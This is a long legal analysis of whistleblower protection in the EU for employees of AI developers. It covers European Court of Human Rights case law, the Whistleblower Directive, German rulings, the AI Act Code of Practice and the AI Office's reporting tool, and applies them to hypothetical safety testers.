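Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. Journalists had used documents from a former PwC auditor to expose the favourable tax deals that multinational companies obtained there. After that, in 2012, Halet offered one of the journalists more documents and handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him, and a criminal court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. On appeal, his sentence was a €1,000 fine.

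The Luxembourg appeal court had applied the *Guja* criteria. It accepted that Halet acted in good faith, that the documents were genuine and that going to the media was the only realistic option. But it thought the documents added nothing essential or new to the debate, and concluded that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest. It acquitted the auditor, who had leaked far more, of handing over documents to the journalist.

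The Grand Chamber found a violation by twelve votes to five. It held that a public debate can need fresh information after it has begun, and that people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. It also found that the tax returns of famous companies helped ordinary taxpayers understand a very technical subject. The judges also weighed the harm to PwC's clients and the public interest in preventing theft and preserving professional secrecy, but found that the public interest in disclosure was greater.

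### Public interest without a breach

The tax practices that Halet exposed were legal in Luxembourg. The European Court of Human Rights could still protect him because it considers whether information matters to the public, and lawful practices can affect people's lives as much as unlawful ones. The court also reasoned that whistleblowing is meant to bring about change, which may include action by companies as well as authorities.

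The judgment describes three kinds of information. Information about unlawful acts carries the most weight, followed by information about acts that are lawful but "reprehensible", and then information that sparks a debate about whether the public interest has suffered harm. The Court first describes this last kind as information about "the functioning of public authorities", but says a few paragraphs later that private companies' conduct may also be of public interest. It is therefore unclear how far a disclosure about a company can rely on public controversy alone. The four judges who wrote the joint dissent thought that Halet's disclosures concerned reprehensible acts and that the majority therefore had no need to create the last category.

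Lawfully releasing a dangerous model could fall into either of the two weaker categories. That would give the Munich tester more protection than the German whistleblower act does.

### Two dismissals in health care

Brigitte Heinisch was a nurse in a Berlin home for the elderly. From January 2003 to October 2004, she and her colleagues repeatedly told management that the home had too few staff to care for patients properly. Inspectors had also found serious shortcomings. Her lawyer wrote to management in November 2004, and after it rejected the accusations, he filed a criminal complaint for fraud. The prosecutor dropped the case. The home dismissed her without notice after a leaflet revealed the complaint, and a German appeal court upheld the dismissal.

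The Strasbourg court found a violation. In *Halet*, it cites her case as an example of internal reporting that didn't work, which justified reporting externally. It also counted in her favour that she had not gone straight to the media. She remained protected even though the criminal case failed.

Lothar Gawlik, deputy chief physician at Liechtenstein's public hospital, acted much faster. In September 2014 he searched the electronic files of patients who had died and concluded that his superior had practised euthanasia. He told a member of parliament the same day and filed a criminal complaint two days later. He knew the electronic files were incomplete, but he did not check the paper ones. Experts who read the paper files found that the patients had received proper palliative care. The hospital dismissed him without notice.

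In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the Court found no violation. It had no reason to doubt Gawlik's good faith, but held that he should have checked such a serious accusation, which damaged the hospital and his superior. It left open whether he also had to report internally first. In *Abgelehnt*, the German campaign group Whistleblower-Netzwerk calls this duty to investigate unreasonable.

The criticism has some force, because Gawlik believed that patients were in immediate danger and a worker who searches through more files risks discovery. But he had access to the paper files, and checking them would have shown that his suspicion was wrong. An AI tester would do the equivalent by reporting a dangerous result from a summary without opening the full test record.

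Heinisch's warnings to management helped her case, and a worker who gives no such warning can lose. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), an energy company dismissed an employee over a letter he sent to a senior state official about the condition of its electricity networks. He knew about the internal channels but had not used them and gave no convincing reason. The Court declared his complaint inadmissible. The Directive is more generous because it lets workers report a breach directly to an authority.

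### Judgments since Halet

The newest examples in the Court's digest, *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), are from 2024. One of them, *Aghajanyan*, closely resembles the AI researcher's case.

Ishkhan Aghajanyan was a senior researcher at an Armenian chemical factory that was 90% owned by a private company. Between 2006 and 2010 he repeatedly warned management about the storage of a flammable by-product and proposed turning it into paint. He then told a newspaper that 1,000 tons of it could ignite at any moment. The factory dismissed him without notice for revealing commercial secrets, and the Armenian courts eventually upheld the dismissal. In 2017 there was an explosion and fire where the factory had stored the substance.

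The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. The Armenian courts had considered only the confidentiality rules, not his motives, his warnings to superiors, the public interest in the risk, any actual harm to the factory or whether a milder penalty would have been enough. They had also treated his statements as secrets, although the factory had called the same statements false.

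So a labour court violates Article 10 if it asks only whether a researcher broke a confidentiality agreement. The Court criticised the missing analysis but did not carry it out itself, so the judgment doesn't establish that Aghajanyan should have won. The Court also did not decide whether he was a whistleblower.

In *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights applied the six criteria to a man who had to pay defamation damages after he wrote to a former colleague's superiors about alleged corruption. The Court cites this case for the rule that protection can cover information obtained after the working relationship ended. This could help a researcher who has left a laboratory and hears of a problem from former colleagues.

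In *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), an actor had told journalists the terms of his contract. The Court found no violation, and he was not a whistleblower because he had not tried to uncover wrongdoing. But Article 10 can also protect workers who are not whistleblowers. In *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), the Court found a violation when a private company dismissed an employee for publishing on a website about subjects related to his work, although he had exposed no wrongdoing. An engineer who publicly argues that AI companies are moving too fast, without revealing anything confidential, could rely on *Herbai*.

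### The six criteria and the Munich tester

Suppose the Munich tester gives a journalist the test results about attacks on hospitals and power grids. The release was lawful, the AI Office already has a full account, and management has rejected the tester's warning. The company then dismisses the tester without notice.

The tester has a good argument for using an outside channel. Under *Halet*, employees can go directly to one, including the media where necessary, if the reported conduct is lawful and part of the employer's normal business, as releasing models is for an AI company. But the company would say that the tester should have gone to the AI Office before the press. The tester could reply that the AI Office already had the results, so only public pressure could change anything. A court might conclude that the right authority knew about the risk and saw no reason to act. The Directive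 has its own conditions for going to the press, but they concern breaches.

Authenticity counts in the tester's favour if the documents are genuine and complete. The test results are facts that others can check, but the estimate of a one in twenty chance of an attack is an opinion. The tester should present it as one and mention any later test that suggests otherwise.

The good faith criterion should also favour the tester, because wanting to slow down AI development is not the same as seeking personal advantage. Selling the results would count as seeking personal advantage, and leaking them to help a competitor that has offered the tester a job might too. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer who had sold information to a journalist lost his case.

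The subject is clearly of public interest, since attacks on hospitals and power grids could kill people in several countries. In *Aghajanyan*, the Court called a similar warning about health and the environment a "very sensitive and important" matter. It is harder to say how much weight the disclosure deserves. The tester would call it reprehensible to release a model after seeing such results, while the company would call the release a careful decision that one employee disagreed with. If the court agrees with the company, the tester has to rely on the weakest category, public debate, and it is uncertain how that category applies to companies.

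Harm is the most uncertain criterion. The company may lose customers, and its confidentiality agreement and trade secret rules will count against the tester. The leak could also endanger the public, because a document that explains how to make the model attack a hospital might help someone do it. The tester would have a much better case if they disclosed the finding but withheld the method.

The severity of the penalty supports the tester's case, because dismissal without notice is the heaviest sanction in labour law and discourages colleagues from speaking up. The company could more easily defend a transfer to another team.

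The tester has a reasonable chance of winning but can't count on it. A tester who sent the same results only to the AI Office would be in a stronger position, because the Office must keep them confidential and can examine them with much less harm to the company or the public.

### Is the test too unpredictable?

The dissenting judges in *Halet* wrote that unlawful conduct is easy to identify, reprehensible conduct is harder to identify, and almost anything could spark a public debate. In their view, this leaves both whistleblowers and prosecutors with difficult choices and uncertain outcomes. *New Wine in Old Bottles* (Foegle, 2023) also finds that the judgment reaffirms whistleblower protection as a human right but falls short of giving whistleblowers a safe way to speak out.

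The history of the case supports them. A smaller panel of the Strasbourg court ruled against Halet in 2021, which alarmed whistleblower and media freedom experts, as Voorhoof (2023) recounts in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg*. The Grand Chamber then reached the opposite result on the same facts. Halet could hardly have predicted the outcome in 2012, since experienced judges still disagreed about it eleven years later.

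The Court replies that it has applied the same criteria since 2008, and that whether a disclosure deserves protection depends on its circumstances. It has deliberately never defined "whistleblower". Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which intervened to argue for greater protection, told the Court that the *Guja* criteria had provided legal certainty for years. A closed definition might also have excluded Halet, whose documents revealed nothing illegal.

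This answer works for judges, who have all the evidence in front of them, but it is less useful to a tester deciding whether to risk their job. Flexibility still helps the Munich tester more than a predictable rule that excludes dangers that break no law, but a statute that expressly covered such dangers would be better than either. Miñarro Yanini (2025) makes a similar criticism in *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities*, calling general freedom of expression "a solution, but not the appropriate one" for workers like Aghajanyan.

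### Protection that comes late

A worker must exhaust domestic remedies before complaining to the Court in Strasbourg, and then has four months to apply. Heinisch was dismissed in 2005 and went through three levels of labour courts and the Federal Constitutional Court before she won in Strasbourg in 2011. Aghajanyan waited from 2010 to 2024 and received €4,500. The Court refused his claim for €15,970 in lost salary because it saw no causal link between the violation and the loss.

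A judgment doesn't by itself give the worker their job back, although German law lets them seek to reopen the national case. It also can't guarantee that the employer won't retaliate again. Guja lost his job a second time after his victory, as Weber reports in *Court rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower*, and had to win a second case, in 2018.

The Strasbourg court needs strong reasons to replace national judges' view with its own if they have examined the facts carefully and balanced the interests by its criteria. The tester's best chance is therefore in the Munich labour court, where their lawyer should raise Article 10 from the start and present evidence on all six criteria. National judges can protect a whistleblower without waiting for Strasbourg, as the court in Luxembourg did when it acquitted the auditor.

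### Article 11 of the EU Charter

Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of expression. Under Article 52(3), Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect them further. The Strasbourg criteria therefore help to interpret Article 11. Recital 31 of the Directive cites both the Charter and the Convention, and describes people who report threats to the public interest as exercising their freedom of expression.

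The Charter has a practical advantage. A national judge who is unsure what it requires can ask the Court of Justice while the case is still running, so the worker doesn't have to lose at every level first. But the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. It clearly applies if the tester reports a breach of the AI Act and relies on the German rules that carry out the Directive.

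The EU Charter probably doesn't apply to a dismissal over a warning that alleges no breach, even in a country whose whistleblower law covers dangers. In *TSN* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the Charter did not govern holiday that Finnish collective agreements granted beyond the EU minimum. By the same reasoning, it would not govern the extra protection that Ireland gives the Dublin tester. The tester might still be able to invoke the Charter through another EU law, for example if the company sued under national trade secret rules that implement an EU directive. Without such a link, a worker who reveals a danger that breaches no law has to rely on Article 10 of the Convention and on national law.

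## What must AI companies offer for reports made inside the company?

If the Munich tester sends the message about the cancelled test to the company's reporting office, the office has a week to acknowledge it and about three months to explain what the company is doing about it. Article 8 of the Directive determines which companies need such an office, Article 9 sets out how the office must work, and Article 16 protects the tester's identity.

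Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. But workers can still choose an internal channel, an authority or both at once, as Koivula and Koch point out.

### Which companies need a channel

Every private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an EU subsidiary with fewer than 50 workers may not need a channel, even if its parent AI group employs thousands worldwide.

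The company must open the channel to its own workers. It may also open it to freelancers, suppliers' staff and former employees, but the Directive doesn't require this. A data labeller at an outside firm can therefore be protected for reporting an AI company even if they can't use its internal channel. The labeller would then have to use their own employer's channel or go to an authority.

A company may run the channel itself or pay a third party, such as a law firm, to run it. The third party must meet the same requirements.

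### From report to feedback

Suppose the Munich tester reports on 1 October 2026. The company must accept written reports, oral reports or both. If it accepts oral reports, it must offer a telephone line or another voice system, and an in-person meeting if the tester asks for one.

The office must acknowledge the report by 8 October. An impartial person or department then has to follow it up, stay in contact with the tester and ask for more information where necessary. The Directive does not define "impartial", but its recitals suggest that a smaller company could give the job to an existing officer who can report directly to the head of the company, such as the head of compliance. Neither the manager who cancelled the test nor a head of safety who approved the release can do the job.

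Follow-up means checking whether the allegation is accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. The company may close the case if it finds nothing wrong. Follow-up must be diligent, so a company that only asks the manager for an explanation, without looking at the test records, has probably not done enough.

The company must give the tester feedback within three months of acknowledging the report, so by 8 January 2027 at the latest. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months start one week after the report was made, which gives the same date. The company must explain what it has done or plans to do, and why. The feedback can be an interim answer, because the Directive sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

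If a tester reports a missing evaluation two weeks before a launch, the company can release the model and still answer within the three-month deadline. The tester therefore has good reason to report to an authority and the company at the same time.

Under the Directive, the company must keep a record of every report and let a worker who reports by telephone or in a meeting check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. That record could help the worker prove that they made a report. The company must also give clear information on how to report to national authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies, so a policy that mentions only the company's own hotline falls short. For a developer of general-purpose models, this information should cover the AI Office.

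### Keeping the tester's name secret

Under Article 16, only the authorised staff who handle reports may know who made one, unless the reporting person explicitly agrees otherwise. The same rule covers any information that would let someone work out the person's identity. If only five people received the manager's message, the reporting office could expose the tester by forwarding a screenshot of it, even with the name removed. Requesting the whole project's test records would be safer, because the request wouldn't point to one message.

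AI companies keep detailed logs of who opens which file. The Directive doesn't forbid such logs, but searching them to find out who made a report would defeat the purpose of confidentiality. Member states must penalise companies that breach confidentiality. If a company uses its own chatbot to sort reports, it must prevent the engineers who can normally read the chatbot's logs from seeing those reports.

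As an exception, the company may have to disclose the tester's identity in a national investigation or a court case, for example so that the manager can mount a defence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the tester must be told beforehand unless a warning would jeopardise the investigation or case.

### What a small start-up owes

A start-up with 20 workers usually doesn't need an internal channel. But a company of any size needs one if it falls under certain EU laws on financial services, money laundering, transport safety or the environment. The AI Act isn't one of those laws, but a start-up that uses AI to manage investments could fall under one of them. A member state may also require smaller companies to have channels after assessing the risks of their activities, particularly to the environment and public health.

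The threshold is based on headcount, which is a poor guide to risk in this industry. A team of 20 that rents enough computing power could train a model with systemic risk. It would then have all the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act but no duty to set up a reporting office.

The start-up still must not retaliate against someone who makes a protected report or try to stop them from reporting. But telling the founder or a manager about a breach might not count as a protected report. Reporting to an authority is safer for an employee of a small German start-up, because the recitals confirm that workers at companies without an internal channel can do this and be protected.

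### US developers with EU subsidiaries

Suppose the two testers work for subsidiaries of a San Francisco developer, the Munich tester for a German one with 80 workers and the Dublin tester for an Irish one with 400. Each subsidiary is above the threshold, so it must have a reporting channel under its own country's law, even though the parent company is American.

The position is less clear if the developer has a branch in Munich, because a branch isn't a separate legal entity. The tester's employer is then the American company, which may have thousands of workers but only 30 in Germany. The Directive doesn't specify whether workers outside the EU count towards the 50-worker threshold.

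A US parent company may already have a reporting system because of Californian law. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and they receive monthly updates. These requirements go further than the Directive's, but they cover far fewer people. A developer that wants one system for both places would have to accept reports on the subjects covered by the Californian law from the wider group of people covered by the Directive.

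### Is one group-wide channel enough?

In 2021 the European Commission told business groups and national experts that, in its view, every subsidiary with 250 or more workers needs its own reporting channel and its own capacity to investigate. Large companies would prefer to run a single hotline from headquarters, but the Commission allows a central channel only in addition to the subsidiaries' own.

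The Commission is more flexible about subsidiaries with 50 to 249 workers, because Article 8(6) lets companies of that size share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Such a subsidiary may use its parent's investigators if it keeps a local channel and tells the person reporting that staff at headquarters will see the report. That person can object and ask for a local investigation, and the subsidiary remains responsible for giving them feedback and dealing with the breach.

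On this view, the Irish subsidiary must handle the Dublin tester's report itself, while the German one can get help from San Francisco if the Munich tester doesn't object. The employment lawyers Zimmer and Humphrey (2022) write in *Petzen?* (German for "snitching") that the Commission's statements caused uncertainty among companies.

Germany sided with the companies in its whistleblower act, which lets an employer entrust its reporting office to a third party. The government's explanatory notes confirm that the third party can be another company in the same group. Mondaq (2024), a guide to the act, adds that a subsidiary using this arrangement should remain responsible for compliance.

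Zimmer and Humphrey (2023) defend the German rule in *Breaking Down Germany's New Whistleblower Protection Act*. They argue that if a company may let an outside firm run its hotline, it should be all the more free to let its parent do so, since the parent has more money and staff. They also doubt that a local office is more effective, since multinational companies usually run their systems in several languages. The Directive's recitals partly support their view by describing channels that receive reports from workers across a corporate group.

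The Commission has a good answer in Article 8(6), which allows only companies with fewer than 250 workers to share resources. That limit would mean little if a larger subsidiary could hand everything to its parent by calling the parent a third party. The comparison between the parent and an outside law firm is also weaker when headquarters ordered the reported conduct. If executives in San Francisco set the launch date that led the manager to drop the safety test, the tester may reasonably trust an outside lawyer more than the parent's compliance team.

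Still, a small local office may have nobody who can judge whether a cybersecurity evaluation was adequate. The Commission's reading fits the text better, but under it a reporting office in Dublin could have to rely on experts in San Francisco without being allowed to tell them who made the report.

### The reported case against Germany

Compliance Kit, a company that sells compliance templates, reports in *HinSchG Group Reporting Channel* (2026) that the Commission objected to group-wide channels on 23 May 2024 in an infringement case over the German rule, INFR(2024)0157. The company also reports that the German justice ministry was still defending such channels in April 2026.

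This claim is open to doubt, because a Commission announcement from that week, reproduced in Kurzy.cz's *Non-transposition of EU legislation*, names Germany only for failing to transpose a directive on carcinogens at work. The case number may belong to that matter. The announcement covers only late transposition, so it doesn't rule out a separate case about group channels. But Compliance Kit also misquotes the German act as expressly allowing affiliated companies to run a joint channel, when the act refers only to a third party.

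In a different case, over Germany's late transposition, the Commission remarked that the German act also fell short of the Directive in substance, so it may well sue over that one day.

The dispute matters more to companies than to the testers. German law accepts a report to a group-wide office, and Irish law treats a report made through an employer-authorised procedure as a report to the employer. Both testers could therefore use a San Francisco hotline that their employers had officially adopted. To be safe, a company can appoint a trained contact in each subsidiary and let workers choose between that contact and headquarters, which is roughly what Compliance Kit recommends. The company would still need a lawful basis under data protection rules for sending a report's personal data to the United States.

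### What the Code of Practice promises staff

The Directive requires internal channels only for reports of breaches, so a company can meet every duty in Article 9 and still turn away a tester who reports that a lawful model is dangerous. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for developers of the most capable models.

Under Measure 8.3 of the safety and security chapter, signatories promote "a healthy risk culture". They also take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way, as the European Commission summarises the measure in its analysis of Commitment 8. The Code then gives examples of what indicates such a culture. Several concern people who raise concerns:

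- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk
- anonymous surveys show that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so
- people use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports
- the company tells staff about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website
- the company doesn't retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks.

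The last example covers information about systemic risks from the signatory's models, whether or not there is a breach, if the person acquired it through work for the signatory and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. If the Munich tester tells the AI Office that a lawfully released model could shut down hospitals, dismissing the tester would go against the Code even though the German whistleblower act probably doesn't apply. The Code's examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, legal action and a hostile work environment.

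It also applies to "any person", with no condition on where they work or which law governs their contract. That could help the engineer in San Francisco and the labeller in Nairobi, who have little or no protection under the Directive.

However, the wording mentions information given to authorities, so it doesn't clearly cover a tester who warns only the company's own safety committee. The other examples suggest that a signatory should welcome such a warning, but they don't expressly rule out punishing the person who gives it. The text also mentions "publishing" information, so it could also cover public disclosures, though the phrase about authorities may apply to publishing too.

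### How the promise changed during drafting

The first two drafts of the Code, from late 2024, asked signatories to provide whistleblowing channels and protections. The third draft, in March 2025, reduced this to a commitment not to retaliate. The final Code, published in July 2025, has no separate commitment on whistleblowing.

| | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
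| People covered | Workers | Any person with information from work for the signatory |
| Subject | Systemic risks | Systemic risks, with reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |
| Yearly notice to staff | An AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one exists | The company's own whistleblower protection policy |
| Force | A commitment of its own | An example of a healthy risk culture |

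The Code's final version protects more people, but in weaker terms. It joins its examples with "and/or", so a signatory can argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture in other ways. But the signatory would struggle to argue this after dismissing someone for warning the AI Office, because the dismissal would strongly discourage other staff from raising concerns.

An expert survey had given the drafters reason to keep a stronger commitment. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce systemic risk. Depending on the risk, between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective, and 99% thought them technically feasible. The protections were among the eight measures the study recommended as priorities. However, only about 8% of the experts worked in industry. The survey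 also assumed that companies would be legally required to carry out each measure and would do it well, whereas the code is voluntary and includes whistleblower protections only as an example.

According to Koivula and Koch, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs separately recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. The third draft of the Code would have required companies to tell staff about a mailbox every year. The final Code has no such requirement for the channel that the Commission later opened, but the Directive partly makes up for this by requiring companies to give information about external channels.

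### Who has signed, and can a worker enforce it?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta refused to sign, so its staff can't cite this promise.

A worker can't sue a company simply for departing from a voluntary code, and the Commission can't give a dismissed tester their job back.

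The worker can still use the promise by telling the AI Office about the dismissal, which may lead the Office to doubt the company's account of how it manages risk. They can also cite the Code in a labour court. A German judge weighing the worker's freedom of expression against the company's interests could reasonably ask why the company punished conduct it had publicly agreed to tolerate.

The tester's best legal argument may come from the company's policy. German courts can treat a promise that an employer makes to all its staff as part of their contracts. If the company promises in its policy that nobody will suffer for reporting a systemic risk to an authority, the tester could argue that the company broke the contract by dismissing them. The argument depends on the wording, and a policy that only describes the company's values would probably not be enough.

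### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over the agreements it had asked departing employees to sign. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that, of the seven leading developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The other six were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek.

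Some of the others had published parts of their rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report that the company was not following the plan. This is narrower than a whistleblower policy, but it covers a broken company promise whether or not anyone has broken the law. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, but it is a general company document that was not written with AI risks in mind.

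No company in the index received an overall grade above C+. That grade covers many subjects besides whistleblowing, so OpenAI's C doesn't mean that its reporting policy is mediocre. Publishing a policy doesn't show that the company follows it, but it does let applicants, contractors and regulators compare the policy with the law.

Employees can check their company's policy against the Directive with the Speak-Up Self-Assessment, a tool that Koivula and Koch recommend. Employees of AI companies may also want to check whether the policy accepts reports of dangers even when no rule has been broken, and whether it names the AI Office.

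AIWI argues that a strong channel at the regulator encourages companies to make their own channels safer and more independent, citing experience in the EU and the United States. A developer whose staff can report anonymously to the AI Office will usually want to hear about a problem before the Office does, so it has a reason to run a hotline that its staff trust.

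## Where can a worker report outside the company?

Under Article 10 of the Directive, the Munich tester can go straight to a competent authority without first reporting to the company. The German whistleblower act encourages workers to report internally first, but a worker who goes to an authority first has the same protection.

Every member state must name authorities to receive these external reports and give them adequate resources. Like a company, an authority has seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to explain what it is doing, though it can take six in justified cases. It can skip the acknowledgement if the worker doesn't want one or if sending one could expose them. Unlike a company, it must also tell the worker the final outcome of any investigation, as far as national procedure allows. Member states may let authorities close reports of clearly minor breaches and,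 when too many reports arrive, deal with the most serious first.

All of this depends on the worker writing to a recipient that the law recognises.

### Recent German rulings

In April 2026, Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) listed a German ruling that limited protection for external reports and had caused concern. The monitor did not name the case, but two recent decisions partly match its description.

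In January 2025, the Düsseldorf regional labour court ruled on the dismissal of a security worker at a city's immigration office, in a case summarised in Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Whistleblower* (2026). He had been taken off duty after complaints that he bullied and threatened colleagues. At the same time, the city was investigating a team leader for racist remarks. In March 2024, the worker and two colleagues emailed many human rights and migrant organisations about "racism in the city administration". The city dismissed him without notice nine days later. The court upheld the dismissal and held that Germany's whistleblower act did not apply, because he had used neither an internal nor an external reporting office and had not relied on any of the exceptions for public disclosures.

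The other is a January 2026 decision of the European Court of Human Rights. A hospital company owned by the City of Munich had dismissed Markus Greimers for reporting alleged shortcomings in its housing management directly to its supervisory board. The German labour courts upheld the dismissal, almost certainly under the law that applied before the whistleblower act, and the European court declared his complaint inadmissible.

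Neither man had written to an authority, so neither decision removes the right to do so. But the Düsseldorf court also repeated an older German rule that loyalty normally obliges employees to raise even criminal conduct internally first, if they can reasonably be expected to. That rule would contradict Article 10 if applied to a report that the whistleblower act covers, but it can still apply to a report outside the act, such as the Munich tester's warning about a lawful model. A tester with that kind of warning is therefore safer telling the company before anyone else. An email to an AI safety charity is not an external report, even if the charity has expertise in the subject.

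A third judgment may matter more to testers. In *2 AZR 51/25* (2025), Germany's highest labour court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, held that the German whistleblower act protects people only against reactions to a report they have actually made, so knowing about a breach is not enough. A pharmaceutical sales representative's manager had signed a consent form in place of a pharmacist, and that evening the manager asked the personnel department to dismiss the representative. The representative reported the signature three days later, and the company dismissed him before the end of the month. He argued that the manager had wanted to prevent the report. The court considered the Directive so clear in requiring an actual report that it saw no need to ask the Court of Justice.

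That report was internal, but the same rule applies to external ones. If a tester tells the company they plan to write to the AI Office and then waits a week, the act's ban on retaliation doesn't apply if the company dismisses them during that week. The Directive requires penalties for employers who hinder reports, but a fine doesn't give the tester the job back, so it is safer to send the report before telling the company.

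The law firm Heuking (2026) describes a line of lower-court decisions that narrow the German act. In one, the labour court in Hamm refused protection for allegations an employee made in a personnel meeting, because the employee had not made them through a reporting channel.

Using the right channel does not always decide the case either. In LArbG Nürnberg's *Wirksamkeit betriebsbedingter Kündigung bei Wegfall des Beschäftigungsbedarfs* (2026), a clinic administrator had reported one of his employer's directors to the Federal Office of Justice in January 2024. The office replied three months later that the act probably applied and that punishable breaches were possible. Prosecutors later opened an investigation. In May the employer dismissed him, claiming that his post was no longer needed. He won under ordinary employment law because the employer could not show this. The sales representative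 could not rely on that law, because it does not protect employees in their first six months.

The employer said it learned who had made the report only in December 2024, from the prosecutors' file. The administrator disputed that the employer had been unaware until then. Either way, a worker who reports a possible crime should expect the accused person's lawyers to read the file eventually.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

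The AI Office is the more specialised recipient for reports from workers at model developers. It opened its online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI called it the world's first channel dedicated to AI, though AIWI had advised on the drafting of the channel's policies.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can use the tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, adds that reports can concern deployers, the companies that use such systems. People outside the EU can use the tool too, but they usually don't have EU protection against retaliation.

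Besides breaches of the AI Act, the Commission welcomes information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to a passage that AIWI quotes. The tester who believes that a lawful model could shut down hospitals can therefore send the Commission the results, but the tester's protection would still depend on national law and freedom of expression.

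A worker can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The tool then provides a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask questions and the worker can answer and follow the case anonymously. This makes anonymous reports more useful, because an official who doesn't understand a test log can ask what it means. The worker needs to keep the login details safe and should not open the inbox on a company laptop.

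Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the worker's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Pingen also mentions certified encryption and restricted access inside the AI Office.

The AI Office has set itself three time limits:

- seven working days to confirm that it has received the report
- fourteen working days to tell the worker whether it is competent to handle the case
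- three months to give feedback on what it has done, or six in exceptional cases.

If the Munich tester sent a report on Thursday 1 October 2026, the confirmation would be due by 12 October and the decision on competence by 21 October. Feedback would be due by early January, or by early April in an exceptional case. A tester who writes two weeks before a launch may therefore not know whether the AI Office will take the case until the model is on the market. The AI Office can act before these deadlines, so it would help to put the launch date at the top of the report.

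The AI Office set these limits for itself, since the Directive's rules on procedure bind member states. AIWI considers it unprecedented for an EU-level body to voluntarily accept the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national bodies. If the AI Office misses a deadline, the worker can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot order them to act.

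AIWI writes that the AI Office will refer cases outside its remit to a suitable national channel. The worker must agree before anyone passes on identifying details, so a referral may in practice mean that the AI Office tells the worker which channel to use. A worker who is referred should ask whether the AI Office has forwarded the report or whether they must send it again.

### The two complaint channels

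The AI Office also runs two channels for complaints, and a worker could easily pick the wrong one.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the company | General-purpose models, and systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Systems under the AI Office's sole charge, but not Articles 53 to 55 | No |
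| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build a system on another provider's model | Articles 53 to 55 only | No |

The complaint tool doesn't cover Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models, so the two testers can't use it to report the missing cybersecurity test. If they tried, they would still have to give their names and contact details.

The complaint tool implements Article 85 of the AI Act, the general right to complain. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, a complainant must name the country where the incident occurred, describe the alleged infringement in detail and keep a reference number for later contact. The AI Office treats the complaint as confidential but may, with the complainant's consent, pass it to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights.

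The third channel is for businesses that build on another company's general-purpose AI model. For example, a company that makes a hiring tool may find that the model's provider has withheld technical information it needs. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must send a signed form, explain why it qualifies and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the allegation. The model must already be on the EU market.

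An engineer at the hiring company who notices the same problem might prefer to let the employer complain. If the employer does not want to upset its supplier, the engineer can consider the whistleblower tool. The engineer has a good case for a professional connection to the model's provider because they deal with it through work.

### Does a report to the AI Office earn the same protection?

The Directive defines a competent authority as a national authority, so the AI Office doesn't qualify. Without a special rule, a worker who reported to the AI Office might lose protection that reporting to a national authority would have secured.

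Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report breaches within its scope to the relevant EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who report externally. The AI Office is part of the Commission, an EU institution that the Directive's recitals name as a recipient of such reports. The Commission is clearly relevant for general-purpose models, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives it exclusive power to enforce the duties that apply to them. Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, so Article 6(4) applies to those reports too.

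German law extends its rules on retaliation to people who report breaches of EU law to the competent EU bodies, provided the whistleblower act covers the breach. The act now lists the AI Act, so the testers should get the same protection for reporting the missing evaluation to those bodies as for reporting it to a national authority. Irish law has a similar provision.

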